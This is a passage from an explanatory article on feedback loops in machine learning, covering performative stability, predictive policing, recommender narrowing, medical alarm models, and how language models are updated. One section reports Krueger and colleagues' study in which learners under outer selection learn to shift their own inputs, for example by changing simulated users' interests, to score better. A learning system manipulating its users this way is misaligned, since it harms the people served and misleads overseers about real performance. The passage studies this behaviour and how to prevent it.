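where P_t is a distribution that the model doesn't affect and α_t is its share. If the share is constant, the factor ρ shrinks to (1 − α)ρ. Take the runaway example again, and suppose half the data come from people who never see the prediction and whose outcomes average zero. Retraining now follows θ → 0.1 + 0.75θ and converges to 0.4. The drawback is that P_t may itself drift, which moves the stable model. Lee and Zrnic's bound on the excess loss grows with the total distance it moves, so retraining on the latest data copes with a slow change of season much better than with rapid, unpredictable swings.

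### Thresholds and online algorithms

Many organisations act on a prediction only when it crosses a threshold, so the problem in the navigation example also arises in practice. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, cite public schools in Wisconsin, which give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating is below a cutoff. The graduation rate jumps at that cutoff, so a tiny change in a student's score can change her prospects a lot. The sensitivity condition then fails for every finite ε. A feed that shows only its top few items behaves much the same way, because a small change in weights can swap one item for another.

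Farina and Perdomo avoid the condition by redefining stability. They allow a mixture of models and pick one at random for each prediction. The mixture is stable if no single model would have had a lower average loss on the data the mixture produces. They prove that many ordinary training methods lead to a stable mixture, however people respond to predictions.

The proof uses regret, the total loss of a sequence of models minus the total loss of the best single model in hindsight. A no-regret algorithm is one whose average regret per round shrinks towards zero. For some algorithms this holds for any sequence of data, even one that an opponent picks after seeing the current model, so it also holds when the current model caused the data. After T rounds, an even mixture of all the models deployed so far is stable to within Regret/T, on average over the randomness in the data.

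One such algorithm, for losses with enough curvature, is retraining on all past data instead of only the latest. In the navigation example the prediction becomes the average of all past outcomes. Starting from 0, it runs

0, 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2, 3/7, …

and closes in on 1/2, which is also the performatively optimal prediction. The road still alternates between jammed and empty, but no fixed prediction would have done better on that record.

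Online gradient descent, which updates the hand-worked click model in small steps, also qualifies if the loss is convex, the weights stay within a fixed range and the step size shrinks in proportion to 1/√t, as AdaGrad's roughly does. The result gives some reason to expect that simple click models updated online won't become unstable through their own feedback. It doesn't extend to the neural networks that have replaced them, because their losses aren't convex.

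A stable model can still perform badly. Farina and Perdomo cite earlier proofs that, in the worst cases, a stable model has the highest performative risk of any model. The guarantee also applies to a model drawn at random from past ones. A company that always serves its newest model doesn't choose this way, so the guarantee describes its whole series of models better than the one in use.

This approach can also require a great many releases. In *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026), the same pair note that a large platform might collect hundreds of thousands of examples a day but release a new model only a few dozen times a year. For convex losses, their new method needs roughly d log(1/δ) releases, where d is the number of weights and δ the permitted error, while the earlier method needs a number that grows as a power of 1/δ.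 The new method needs far fewer releases for a model with a few dozen weights and a strict error target, but a model with a billion weights would still need over a billion. They also prove that, for very small δ, no method can do much better in the worst case. If the older conditions hold with ρ at most 1, averaging the weights of the models in the new method's mixture gives a single stable model.

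### People with memories, models without curvature

The basic theory assumes that the data depend only on the current model. As Kehrenberg and colleagues put it, the environment reacts to each model as if it were the first one deployed. But someone's taste in music depends on years of recommendations, and a user who left because of last month's model doesn't come back when the company replaces it.

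Memory can also make a model look settled when it isn't. Suppose visitors to the video site change their habits slowly, so that in each round the data move only a tenth of the way towards what the current model would eventually produce. The first retraining still gives θ = 0.2, but the second gives 0.204 instead of 0.24. An engineer who saw the weight change by only 0.004 might conclude that the loop had converged, although the model is still 0.046 short of its stable value. Closing 90% of that gap would take another 28 retrainings.

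Farina and Perdomo's first paper extends their result to data that depend on the whole history of models. The average loss of a no-regret algorithm still approaches that of the best fixed model on the same data. But this comparison holds the data fixed, so it does not show what listeners would have come to like if the service had recommended other music all along. That question is more important if the concern is how a recommender affects people.

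Veprikov, Afanasyev and Khritankov (2024), in *A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect in Machine Learning*, place the memory in the data, which mix with the model's predictions and carry over from round to round. In their analysis, the errors can either spread without limit or shrink towards zero. Shrinking errors don't necessarily mean that the model is getting better. If buyers pay whatever a house-price model predicts, its predictions will match the sale prices whether or not those prices are sensible.

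Convexity is the other weak assumption. Even for a linear model, the standard squared and logarithmic losses don't meet the original condition without an added penalty on large weights, because some changes to the weights don't affect the prediction on a given example. Neural networks are even further from meeting it. Khorsandi and colleagues require strong convexity only in the model's predictions, which is much easier to satisfy, but they also assume that the set of available models is convex. That assumption can fail too, because averaging the predictions of two networks generally gives a function that no single network of the same size can reproduce exactly. For losses that aren't convex, Anagnostides and colleagues describe a weaker kind of stability, in which no small change to the weights would noticeably reduce the loss on the model's own data.

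The theorem also assumes that retraining on the same data always produces the same model, which wasn't true of Google's neural ads models. The theory explains well what can make a feedback loop converge or diverge, but nobody can compute ρ for a large recommender and use it to tell whether the system is safe.

### Will a learner steer its users?

Ordinary retraining never arrives at the video site's optimal model, because it treats the data as fixed and ignores its own effect on them. A process that compares deployed models by their later results can find it. The table gives the average loss of each model on each group of visitors, once their habits have adjusted to the model they saw:

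| Model | Visitors who saw the stable model | Visitors who saw the optimal model |
|---|---|---|
| Stable, θ = 0.25 | 0.1875 | 0.1792 |
| Optimal, θ = 1/3 | 0.1944 | 0.1833 |

The stable model predicts better for both groups. But an A/B test, which shows each model to its own random group of users, compares 0.1875 with 0.1833 and picks the exaggerating model, only because that model has made its users more predictable.

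Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether adding an outer selection process would lead a learner to cause drift in its own inputs, which they call auto-induced distributional shift. They say that an incentive to cause this drift is present if doing so would improve performance, and hidden if the learner behaves as though the incentive weren't there. They worry that a harmless-looking change to the training method could reveal a hidden incentive.

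The outer process was population-based training, a common way to tune settings such as learning rates. Several learners train in parallel, and at regular intervals copies of the best 20% replace the worst 20%. The copies include the weights, so the process can select directly for weights that have changed the environment in a useful way.

In one of their tests, a learner plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting always earns 0.5 more than cooperating in the current round but reduces the next round's reward by 1. The researchers set the learner to maximise only the current reward, so it should defect. If it cooperated, it would be giving up reward now to improve its future situation. In the other test, the learner predicts two random numbers that average zero. Predicting more than 0.5 for one of them is a mistake, but it makes the other easy to predict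 at the next step by removing its randomness.

Simple learners almost never took the long-term option in either test. They often took it under population-based training with a large population, even though the performance measure hadn't changed. Shorter intervals between selections made them choose it more often.

It happened even when selection took place after every step, so a longer time horizon can't be the full explanation. The likely reason is that cooperating now correlates with having cooperated in the last round, so cooperators tend to be in a good situation and score well. Q-learning, another common algorithm, which estimates the value of each action from experience, was misled by the same correlation without any outer process. In three of five runs, it kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time.

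The researchers then simulated a news recommender. Showing a topic always increased a user's interest in it, and users came more or less often depending on how much they liked the top article. They compared a small neural network trained in the ordinary way with the same network under population-based training, using 20 learners and selection every ten steps. Population-based training improved accuracy faster, but it also changed users' interests sooner and further and shifted the mix of users faster. Above 60% accuracy, it caused more change than ordinary training did at the same accuracy. Runs typically ended with a single type of user left. Because the simulation guaranteed some shift under any algorithm, the result shows only that outer selection can amplify that shift.

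Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy called context swapping, in which learners rotate through separate copies of the environment. When a learner changes its users, the next learner gets the benefit, so selection no longer favours the one that made the change. In the two simple tests, this reduced the behaviour to nearly the level seen with ordinary training, except in some cases with small populations and short intervals. It didn't work well in the news simulation.

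A company that runs A/B tests and keeps the winners performs the same selection more slowly. A few tests a year apply far less selection pressure than selecting every ten steps, but automated tuning across hundreds of variants comes closer. A test that ends before users change can't reward a model for changing them, but it also can't detect the resulting harm.

As a check based on the table, the company could briefly swap the models between the two groups at the end of a test and see whether the advantage stays with the model or with the users. If it stays with the users, the winning version has changed them or driven some away. That isn't always bad. Krueger and colleagues give the example of a collision warning that changes its own data by preventing crashes, and a recommender may likewise help people discover things they are glad to find.

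The swap has to use frozen weights, because a model that keeps learning will learn from the effects of the test. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) analyses what happens when a platform temporarily promotes a type of content that its recommender had rarely shown and so had learned little about. The promotion produces the missing data, the recommender updates, and engagement can stay higher after the promotion ends. Someone reading the results might conclude that the promotion had changed people's tastes, when the recommender had only learned what they already liked.

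## Feedback loops observed in recommendation, policing and medicine

A gap in a recommender's data can persist through retraining, because the system is unlikely to show content it has little data on and so collects little more. In other loops, exposure changes people's tastes, a successful warning prevents the outcome that would have shown it was needed, or opponents adapt to each update. Researchers have studied these loops mostly through proofs and simulations. Field evidence is scarcer, and some field results on recommendations suggest smaller effects than the simulations do.

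### Outcomes the system never sees

A bank learns whether an applicant repays a loan only if it lends to her. Models trained on this kind of data correct overestimates more readily than underestimates. If an online shop's model overrates a rain jacket, visitors see the jacket and don't click, and the estimate falls, but if the model underrates it, few visitors see it and the estimate hardly changes.

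Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, modelled feedback loops in software that uses past crime records to decide where to send patrols. In their simplest model, one officer covers two districts, A and B. An urn holds one ball for each recorded crime, red for A and black for B. Each day the officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the matching district. If she finds a crime there, she adds another ball of the same colour. She learns nothing that day about crime in the other district.

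If crime is equally common in both districts, each should get half the patrols. But B's long-run share of patrols is random, and its distribution depends only on how many balls of each colour the urn held at the start. If the urn started with one ball of each colour, every share from 0% to 100% is equally likely.

Now suppose a patrol finds a crime 10% of the time in A and 11% of the time in B. With n_A red and n_B black balls, the chance that the next ball added is black is

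0.11n_B / (0.10n_A + 0.11n_B).

When the colours are equally common, this is 52.4%, which is B's correct share of patrols. When 60% of the balls are black, it is 62.3%, so the share of black balls keeps rising. Ensign and colleagues prove that B eventually gets all the patrols.

This can take a very long time. With large numbers of balls, n_B grows roughly in proportion to n_A to the power 1.1. If each district starts with 100 records, the two together must add about 300,000 more before B gets two-thirds of the patrols, which takes nearly 8,000 years at one patrol a day. When crime rates are this close, the starting records and early luck affect where patrols go much more than the true difference in crime does.

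The feedback loop develops faster when crime rates differ more between districts and when the model discards old data sooner. Ensign and colleagues simulated two districts of Oakland, California, using estimates of drug use as the true crime rates and giving each ball in the urn model a 1% chance of disappearing every day. The district with more crime should have received 56.7% of the patrols, but its share approached 100% over 1,000 simulated days.

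Crime reports from residents help limit the feedback loop because they come from both districts, wherever the officer goes. In a second Oakland pair, the busier district's correct share was 61.0%. If reports and patrol discoveries count equally, the paper's formula for an urn without forgetting puts that share at about 66%, which is too high but far from runaway feedback.

The paper also proposes a correction. When the officer finds a crime, she draws a second ball and records the crime only if that ball is the other colour, so she drops a larger share of the crimes she finds in the district she visits more often. Suppose A gets 90% of the patrols. In 1,000 days she finds about 90 crimes in A and 11 in B. She records 10% of those in A and 90% of those in B, which leaves 9 and 9.9, the same 10 to 11 ratio as the true crime rates. In simulations, the correction brought the urn close to the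 right shares. It also worked on PredPol, a commercial policing program, though the predictions remained noisy.

All of this assumes that the police find crime in proportion to how much there is. If officers in one district record twice as many of the offences they see, the correction preserves that bias. An essay from the American Mathematical Society quotes Kristian Lum and William Isaac, who first simulated the loop in Oakland, as saying of predictive policing that "it is predicting future policing, not future crime". The proof and the simulations show that the loop can occur, but not how often it occurs in real police departments, where commanders can overrule the software.

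### Recommendations that narrow what people choose

In the policing model, the crime rates stay fixed and only the records are distorted. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) similarly kept people's preferences fixed in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*. They simulated 100 people, each of whom picked one item at every step. An item in tenth place needed more than six times the appeal of the one in first place to be chosen over it.

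To measure how similar two people's choices were, the researchers divided the number of items both had picked by the number at least one had picked. Two people who each picked ten items, five of them in common, score 5/15, or 33%. Some overlap is desirable because people with similar tastes should like the same things, so they compared each result with the overlap under an ideal recommender that knows everyone's true preferences.

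When the recommender was trained only once, people became slightly more alike than under the ideal recommender, but this extra similarity then faded. When it was retrained at every step, the extra similarity kept growing, and people didn't get more out of what they chose. Those who benefited least from the recommendations tended to have the most excess overlap with their nearest neighbour.

*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) also models changes in users' interests. In its simulation, a user with interest μ in an item clicks on it with probability σ(μ). Her interest then changes by δ if she clicks and by −δ if she doesn't. The value of δ varies between items and can be negative, in which case clicking lowers her interest. For an item with δ = 0.01 and a starting interest of 1, she initially clicks 73% of the time. After the system has shown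 her the item 500 times, her interest averages about 5, and she clicks 99% of the time.

The system showed the user 5 of 100 items at each step. Under every method except random selection, both the items shown and the user's strongest interests soon narrowed to five. In this model, greater accuracy sped up the change in the user's interests. A recommender that knew her current interests exactly changed them faster than two standard algorithms that had to learn them from her clicks.

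Jiang and colleagues also prove that, under fairly mild conditions, a user's interest in any item the system keeps showing eventually becomes extreme, even if the system picks items at random. The conditions don't hold for someone who gets bored. In a simpler version of the model, interest settles at a fixed level if strong interest tends to fall back. Whether real users' interests become extreme therefore depends on how their tastes respond to repetition, which researchers have to assume when they build a simulation.

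A recommender can also increase the variety of products each person buys while reducing the variety bought by all customers together. Suppose ten customers each buy two products that nobody else buys, 20 products in all. After a recommender is introduced, each customer buys the same three bestsellers and only one product of their own. Each now buys four different products instead of two, but together they buy only 13. Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025), in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, found this pattern when they simulated periodically retrained recommenders on Amazon purchase data. Demand shifted towards a few popular items, and with some recommenders customers' purchases also became more alike over time. According to *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026), studies of live users often conflict on whether recommendations make consumption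 more diverse. Some of the conflict may arise because some studies measure individuals and others measure whole markets.

### Experiments with viewers

Many public fears about recommenders concern political attitudes. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, tested these fears by building a site that looked like YouTube and running four experiments with 8,883 people in total. In the first three, participants started with a video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose each further video from four suggestions, watching up to five in total. The researchers randomized whether two or three of the suggestions took the same side as the video just watched.

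The slanted suggestions changed what people watched. The share of liberal videos rose by 6 percentage points among liberals and fell by 12 among conservatives. Attitudes barely changed. On a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), the only clear effects were shifts of 0.03 and 0.05 in two groups, both in the third experiment. The design could reliably detect effects of about 0.02 to 0.04, and it did detect the effect of the starting video on moderates' views, so a persuasive effect is less likely to have gone undetected. In the fourth experiment, giving some people videos that became steadily more extreme also had little effect.

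Participants watched for 23 minutes on average, which is much longer than in most persuasion experiments but too short to show much about the effects of years of daily use. Liu and colleagues also say they can't rule out effects on small, vulnerable groups or with other topics.

The experiment also did not include retraining. The researchers had collected YouTube's recommendations beforehand, so no model learned from the participants' choices. Those choices did shift, and a live recommender would have trained on them. The experiment's result is evidence against rapid mass radicalisation, but only weak evidence against the narrowing that Chaney and colleagues simulated, which can occur without any change in attitudes.

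Other evidence is mixed. Liu and colleagues describe a longer experiment on more than 2,000 frequent YouTube users, in which nudges towards balanced news changed what people watched but had no detectable effect on their attitudes. In another study, automated accounts with a history of extreme videos switched to moderate ones, and YouTube's recommendations soon became more moderate too. Jiang and colleagues cite an analysis of the film site MovieLens, which found that the films users were recommended and the films they watched became less varied over time. But variety fell less for users who followed the recommendations than for those who ignored them, so the recommender may not have been the cause.

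### When a warning works

In medicine, a model that helps doctors prevent deaths can distort the data later used to retrain it. Suppose 40 of every 100 intensive-care patients with a certain pattern of test results die. A model trained on these cases raises an alarm for the pattern, doctors step in, and only 20 die. The hospital's records now show a 20% risk of death for patients with the pattern. If the alarm goes off only above 30%, a model retrained on these records won't raise it. Doctors then stop stepping in, deaths return to 40 per 100, and the next retraining restores the alarm.

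In *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022) simulated this loop with the records of 130,000 intensive-care patients. They divided the data into ten periods. In each period, a model flagged patients likely to die. For a fraction of the patients it flagged correctly, the researchers changed the recorded outcome from death to survival, as if treatment had worked. They then retrained the model on the altered records.

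Even when only 5% of correct alarms saved a patient, one retraining cut the AUC from 0.82 to 0.74. With the alarm set to catch 90% of deaths, specificity (the share of survivors who trigger no alarm) fell from 44% to 27%. Performance levelled off after one or two retrainings, and the retrained models tended to underestimate risk.

The prevented deaths may not account for all of this loss. The simulation also assumed that doctors would neglect some patients whom the model classified as safe, and that 1% of those who would have survived would die as a result. If 100 of 1,000 patients would die, the model flags 90 of them, and treatment saves four or five. The model doesn't flag about 400 of the patients who would have survived, and neglect kills four of them. To keep catching 90% of deaths, the next model has to flag many more patients who look healthy. Neglect could therefore explain a good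 part of the extra false alarms.

A model can also degrade the data used to train another model. Vaid and colleagues simulated a model that helps doctors prevent kidney injury, then used the resulting records to train a second model to predict death. Of the 1,074 deaths in the second model's training data, 404 followed a kidney injury. When 5% of the first model's correct alarms worked, 18 of those deaths disappeared from the records and the second model's specificity fell from 63% to 58%. When 50% worked, 185 deaths disappeared and specificity fell to 54%.

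ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) summarises the study's results, which later appeared in a medical journal. Retraining a model once lost between 9% and 39% of its original specificity, so the fall from 44% to 27% is at the severe end of that range. Two models running at once reduced each other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%, because acting on one prediction can change the patient's condition enough to make the other out of date. An accompanying editorial compared the problem to language models deteriorating when trained on their own output. The study used data from real patients but simulated the alarms and their effects, so these figures don't measure how much accuracy any hospital has lost.

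### Accurate predictions that harm patients

A model can also make patients worse off while its predictions appear to improve. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer because of its side effects. The hospital builds a model of six-month survival and treats only patients with good prospects. Patients with fast-growing tumours have worse prospects, so they lose the treatment, even though their tumours respond better to it.

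With invented numbers and two groups of equal size, the result might look like this:

| | Everyone treated | Model decides |
|---|---|---|
| Survival, fast-growing tumours | 40% | 20% |
| Survival, slow-growing tumours | 70% | 70% |
| Survival, all patients | 55% | 45% |
| AUC of the model | 65% | 75% |

Using the model has widened the gap between survivors and non-survivors, so it now separates them better, and an engineer who looked only at AUC would call the deployment a success.

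Conversely, a model can appear to get worse because it is helping patients. Suppose a model distinguishes people with a 30% risk of a heart attack from people with a 10% risk, and the higher-risk group is given a drug that halves their risk. If the groups are of equal size, the AUC falls from 66% to 56%, and a hospital might withdraw the model even though its use is preventing heart attacks.

Checking calibration, or comparing predicted with observed rates, does reveal the change. The radiotherapy model predicted 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but only 20% survived. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model calibrated before and after deployment has made no useful difference to treatment. Either doctors treat patients as they did before, or they have changed treatment only where it has no effect.

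Their analysis covers a single deployment, but retraining would make the harm harder to see. A model retrained on the new records would predict 20% survival for fast-growing tumours and would be calibrated again. It would be performatively stable, but its use would still deny treatment to the patients who benefit from it.

The proof assumes one yes-or-no feature, such as fast or slow growth, and an earlier policy of treating either everyone or no one. In the paper's numerical experiments, harmful models whose AUC stayed level or rose, sometimes by more than 0.1, also appeared with quite ordinary treatment effects. These results do not show how often hospitals use such models.

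### Opponents who adapt

Spammers and fraudsters change their behaviour because a model has learned to recognise it. Suppose a payment company's model blocks large purchases made at night. Thieves switch to small daytime purchases, and the company retrains the model on the latest month's data. If the new model no longer blocks large night-time purchases, the thieves can go back to them. A model trained on a longer history would block both patterns, but it would also block more honest customers.

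Frequent retraining helps more here than in the other loops. Suppose a new trick costs $3,000 to develop and earns $1,000 a day until the model detects it. The thief makes a $4,000 profit if retraining takes a week, but loses $2,000 if it takes a day. However, when the company blocks a payment, it may never learn whether the payment was fraudulent, so it loses some of the outcome data it needs. This argument rests on incentives and invented figures, so it is weaker evidence than a simulation built on real data.

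### Deliberate exploration

The most direct remedy for missing outcomes is to collect some of them. The online shop could fill 2% of its displays with products drawn at random from its whole range, log the probability of each draw, and train on the results. An underrated rain jacket would then sometimes be shown, and its sales could correct the model's low estimate.

If the usual products get clicks 4% of the time and random ones 1%, the shop loses 1.5% of its clicks by showing the random ones. It can reduce the loss by favouring products it knows little about. One of the algorithms Jiang and colleagues tested does this by trying every new item before returning to the old ones. When the range of items was large, it slowed the narrowing of interests more than the other learning algorithm did.

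Exploration is less reliable when exposure changes tastes. In the same simulations, a little randomness made a perfectly informed recommender narrow users' interests faster, because it found items that more strongly reinforced users' interest in them. More randomness slowed the narrowing again. Continuous exploration combined with a steady supply of new items worked best.

The acceptable amount of exploration depends on whom the mistakes harm and how badly. A dull film suggestion wastes a few minutes. Random patrols may subject people to stops and searches they would otherwise have avoided, and a loan made to gather data can leave the borrower with a debt she can't repay.

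### Weighting by the chance of being shown

Even with some exploration, the log contains far more of what the model favours. Inverse weighting corrects for this by counting each example in proportion to 1/p, where p is the probability that the system would show it. Google's ads model similarly gives more weight to the non-clicks that remain after sampling.

Suppose 1,000 hikers and 1,000 other people visit the shop. The shop shows the rain jacket to each hiker with probability 0.8 and to each of the others with probability 0.1. Among those who see it, hikers click 10% of the time and the others click 2% of the time.

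| | Saw the jacket | Clicks | Weight, 1/p | Weighted clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hikers | 800 | 80 | 1.25 | 100 |
| Others | 100 | 2 | 10 | 20 |

The raw click rate is 82/900, or 9.1%. The weighted estimate is 120/2,000, or 6%, which is the rate the shop would see if it showed the jacket to everyone. Ensign and colleagues point out that their policing correction works on the same principle, except that it drops records at random instead of giving them less weight. In a preliminary test, Chaney and colleagues found that weighting could make people's choices both less alike and more useful to them.

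Weighting makes the estimate noisier. One more click from the other visitors would have raised it from 6% to 6.5%. With a display probability of 0.001, a single click would count as a thousand. Engineers can cap the weights, but that brings back some of the bias. Weighting also provides no information about items the system never shows. A feed that always displays its top five items gives every other item a display probability of zero, so it has to show some of them occasionally before weighting can help.

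Weighting raises an ethical problem because it can make bad records seem authoritative. It corrects for where the police patrolled, but not for whom they chose to arrest there. A department that called the corrected figures unbiased would mislead the people it polices.

### A group the model doesn't affect

An operator can also withhold the model from some people and compare outcomes between the two groups. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a trial that randomly chooses which caregivers have access to the model. Randomising caregivers instead of patients makes sense because a doctor who has seen the model's advice on one patient may apply it to the next. In the radiotherapy example, survival would be 55% without the model and 45% with it, a harm that the AUC did not show. Comparing the same hospital before and after deployment is easier but less reliable, because other policies may have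 changed in the meantime.

The untouched group also provides clean training data. In the intensive-care example, patients whose doctors had no alarm would still die 40% of the time, so a model retrained on their records would still warn about such patients. But a small group gives only a rough estimate. With 50 patients, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points, so chance could put the estimate below the 30% at which the alarm goes off.

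If the alarm halves the death rate, withholding it from those 50 patients leads to about 10 avoidable deaths. A trial is easy to defend while nobody knows whether the model helps, but once the evidence shows that it does, withholding it just to keep the training data clean becomes very hard to justify. A film site can withhold recommendations from some users without this ethical problem, though the catalogue they see may still be shaped by what everyone else watches.

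Hospitals that can't set aside a group of patients can still record when a prediction changed someone's care. In Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, Vaid recommends setting up such tracking promptly. His team simulated two ways of using this information: adding it to the model's inputs and leaving the affected patients out of the training data. Both helped, but neither fully restored specificity after retraining. Leaving these patients out is a problem because the model had flagged them as being in danger, and the next version needs such examples to recognise that danger.

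## How large language models are updated, compared with recommendation models

The feedback loops described so far begin when a model trains on data that its own outputs have changed. Most large language models don't do this while in service. Their weights stay fixed, and the learning that people often think they see in chatbots comes from text in the prompt (S&P Global, 2026). Developers change the weights in occasional large steps, and users get the changes only with a new release.

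### From pretraining to a named release

Developers pretrain a large language model on a fixed collection of text. They then train it further, usually with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce example answers, followed by reinforcement learning. After that, they freeze the weights, test the model and release it under a name. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* illustrates this cycle with an imaginary coding assistant called CodeBot, whose users work with the same frozen weights for months.

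Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that praising a good answer does not change the model's weights in the months between updates. When a chatbot appears to remember a user, software has fetched notes about the user from a separate database and added them to the context.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026 and its successor, Claude Fable 5.1, 84 days later. A recommender that updates once a minute, as Monolith does, would send out about 121,000 updates in that time. A new language model doesn't always have newer knowledge. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* lists January 2026 as the training data cutoff for Claude Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, so the differences between them must come mostly from something other than newer text.

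### How old the knowledge is at release

Developers publish a knowledge cutoff for each model, the date at which its training data end. Several leading models of 2026 were released a few months after their cutoffs. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* and *Claude Fable 5.1* give both dates. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the cutoff, and AWS's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the launch date on Amazon's cloud service.

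| Model | Data up to | Released | Age of newest data at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | January 2026 | June 9, 2026 | 4 months |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | June 2026 | September 1, 2026 | 2 months |
| GPT-6 Astra | April 30, 2026 | September 8, 2026 | 4 months |

A language model's stated cutoff date may not apply to every subject. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* gives a cutoff of March 2026 but warns that in some domains the model's knowledge may stop at January 2025, like that of the older Gemini 3 family. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* dates that document September 2, 2026, so the model's knowledge in those domains may have been 19 months old by then. Google probably refreshed an older model with newer text on some subjects.

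Anthropic also distinguishes the date its training data end from the date through which a model's knowledge is reliable. For Claude Haiku 4.5, these dates are July 2025 and February 2025. People keep writing about events for years, so text collected up to a given date includes less about the months just before it. Anthropic still listed Haiku 4.5 among its current models in September 2026, 18 months after the model's reliable knowledge ended.

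Search fills much of this gap by putting recent pages into the model's context. Fable 5.1's context holds a million tokens, or about 555,000 words. Twenty news articles of 1,000 words each would fill less than 4% of it and cost 36 cents at Anthropic's list price of $10 per million tokens. But the user pays again for each conversation that needs the same articles, whereas the expense of training on them would be incurred once and shared among all users. Search also helps only when the model runs one. A question about the best way to use a software library may not seem to need a search, and the model then gives advice that was right for last year's version.

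### Continued pretraining

To move a model's knowledge cutoff, developers can retrain from scratch or use continued pretraining, which trains an existing model further on a large body of newer text. Experiments since 2023 have shown that developers don't need to retrain on everything the model already learned plus the new material, contrary to what Transformer's article says.

The main difficulty is the learning rate, the size of each training step. Pretraining typically raises it briefly at the start and then lowers it along a curve:

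η(t) = η_min + ½(η_max − η_min)(1 + cos(πt/T)),

where T is the length of the run. The large early steps make fast progress and the small late ones let the weights settle. By the end, the rate is often a tenth of its maximum. If developers simply continue at that rate, the model takes in new text slowly. If they raise it again, the model adapts faster, but the larger steps also overwrite more of what it learned before.

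*Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2023) studied how to raise the learning rate again, using a model with 410 million weights. In the best-known follow-up, *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models*, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024) found no noticeable difference between raising the rate immediately and raising it gradually over up to the first 2% of training. Raising the rate and then lowering it again increased both adaptation to the new text and forgetting of the old. They then replayed old text during training, as the shop did with its winter sales.

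In a test of this combination, a model was pretrained on 300 billion tokens, mostly in English, then trained further on another large English collection, with 5% of the tokens drawn from the old data. It matched the loss and average score on standard tests of a model trained from scratch on both collections, using about half the computation. This held for both a small model and one with 10 billion weights. When the new data was in German instead of English, 25% of the tokens had to come from the old data.

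Continued pretraining saves more computation as updates accumulate. Suppose ten equal batches of text arrive in sequence. Retraining from scratch after each one means processing 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 batches, while continued pretraining processes ten. But each rise in the learning rate causes some forgetting, so Ibrahim and colleagues also proposed schedules that avoid raising it again. The main run holds the rate constant indefinitely. When a release is due, developers copy the weights and lower the rate only for the copy, and the main run continues from the original weights.

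*TiC-LM* (2025), a benchmark from researchers at Apple and elsewhere, uses 114 successive snapshots of the web to test how models handle change over time, rather than a switch from one web collection to another. On general web pages, continued training with a fixed share of old data reached about the same loss as retraining from scratch, with 2.6 times less computation. Replaying old data was essential there but mattered less in some specific domains, such as code documentation, perhaps because old pages describe commands that no longer work. The right amount of replay therefore depends on whether the old text is still true, so one ratio for the whole collection can't suit every subject.

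### Changing behaviour without losing knowledge

Reinforcement learning also changes the weights, but it tends to damage earlier abilities less than supervised fine-tuning does. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found that, at similar performance on a new task, reinforcement learning preserved much more of what the model could do before. Models forgot more when their answers on the new task were further from the old model's, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is also used in drift alarms.

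An invented example shows why the distance differs. Suppose a model answers a certain kind of question by method A 30% of the time and by method B 1% of the time, both correctly, and gets it wrong the other 69%. Reinforcement learning uses on-policy data, meaning answers that the current version of the model has produced itself. It rewards correct answers by either method, so in the ideal case A and B keep their 30 to 1 ratio and grow to 97% and 3%. The divergence from the original model is

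ln(1/0.31) = 1.17,

the lowest possible for a model that is always right. Now suppose a human expert writes the example answers for supervised fine-tuning and happens to prefer B. The model learns to use B every time, and the divergence is ln(1/0.01) = 4.6. Both models are always right, but the second has moved much further from where it started.

Supervised fine-tuning doesn't have to cause more forgetting, though. The distance would also have been small if the example answers had been close to the model's own. The finding also concerns new skills more than new facts, because a model can't be rewarded for naming the winner of an election held after its training cutoff unless it sometimes guesses the name.

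### Weights that change during use

Researchers at Google have tried building models that update some of their weights while answering. Their design Titans, first published in December 2024, adds a small memory network M to a core whose weights stay frozen. The model turns each piece of input into a pair of vectors, a key k and a value v, and the memory learns to produce the value from the key. Leaving out a momentum term, the update is

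M ← (1 − α)M − θ∇‖M(k) − v‖²,

where the gradient is taken with respect to the memory's weights. An input that the memory already predicts well changes almost nothing, and a surprising one changes a lot. The factor 1 − α makes old contents fade. Earlier training has taught the rest of the model what to store and how fast to let it go.

Hope, a later design from the same group, lets different blocks of weights change at different speeds, so that fast blocks pick up new material and slow ones retain it. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes a test in which a model had to learn two rare languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other from text in its context. An ordinary model forgot the first language when it learned the second. A model with memory that updated at three different speeds did nearly as well as if it had learned only one. The experiments are small by commercial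 standards. The largest Titans model had 760 million weights, and the largest Hope model trained from scratch had 1.3 billion.

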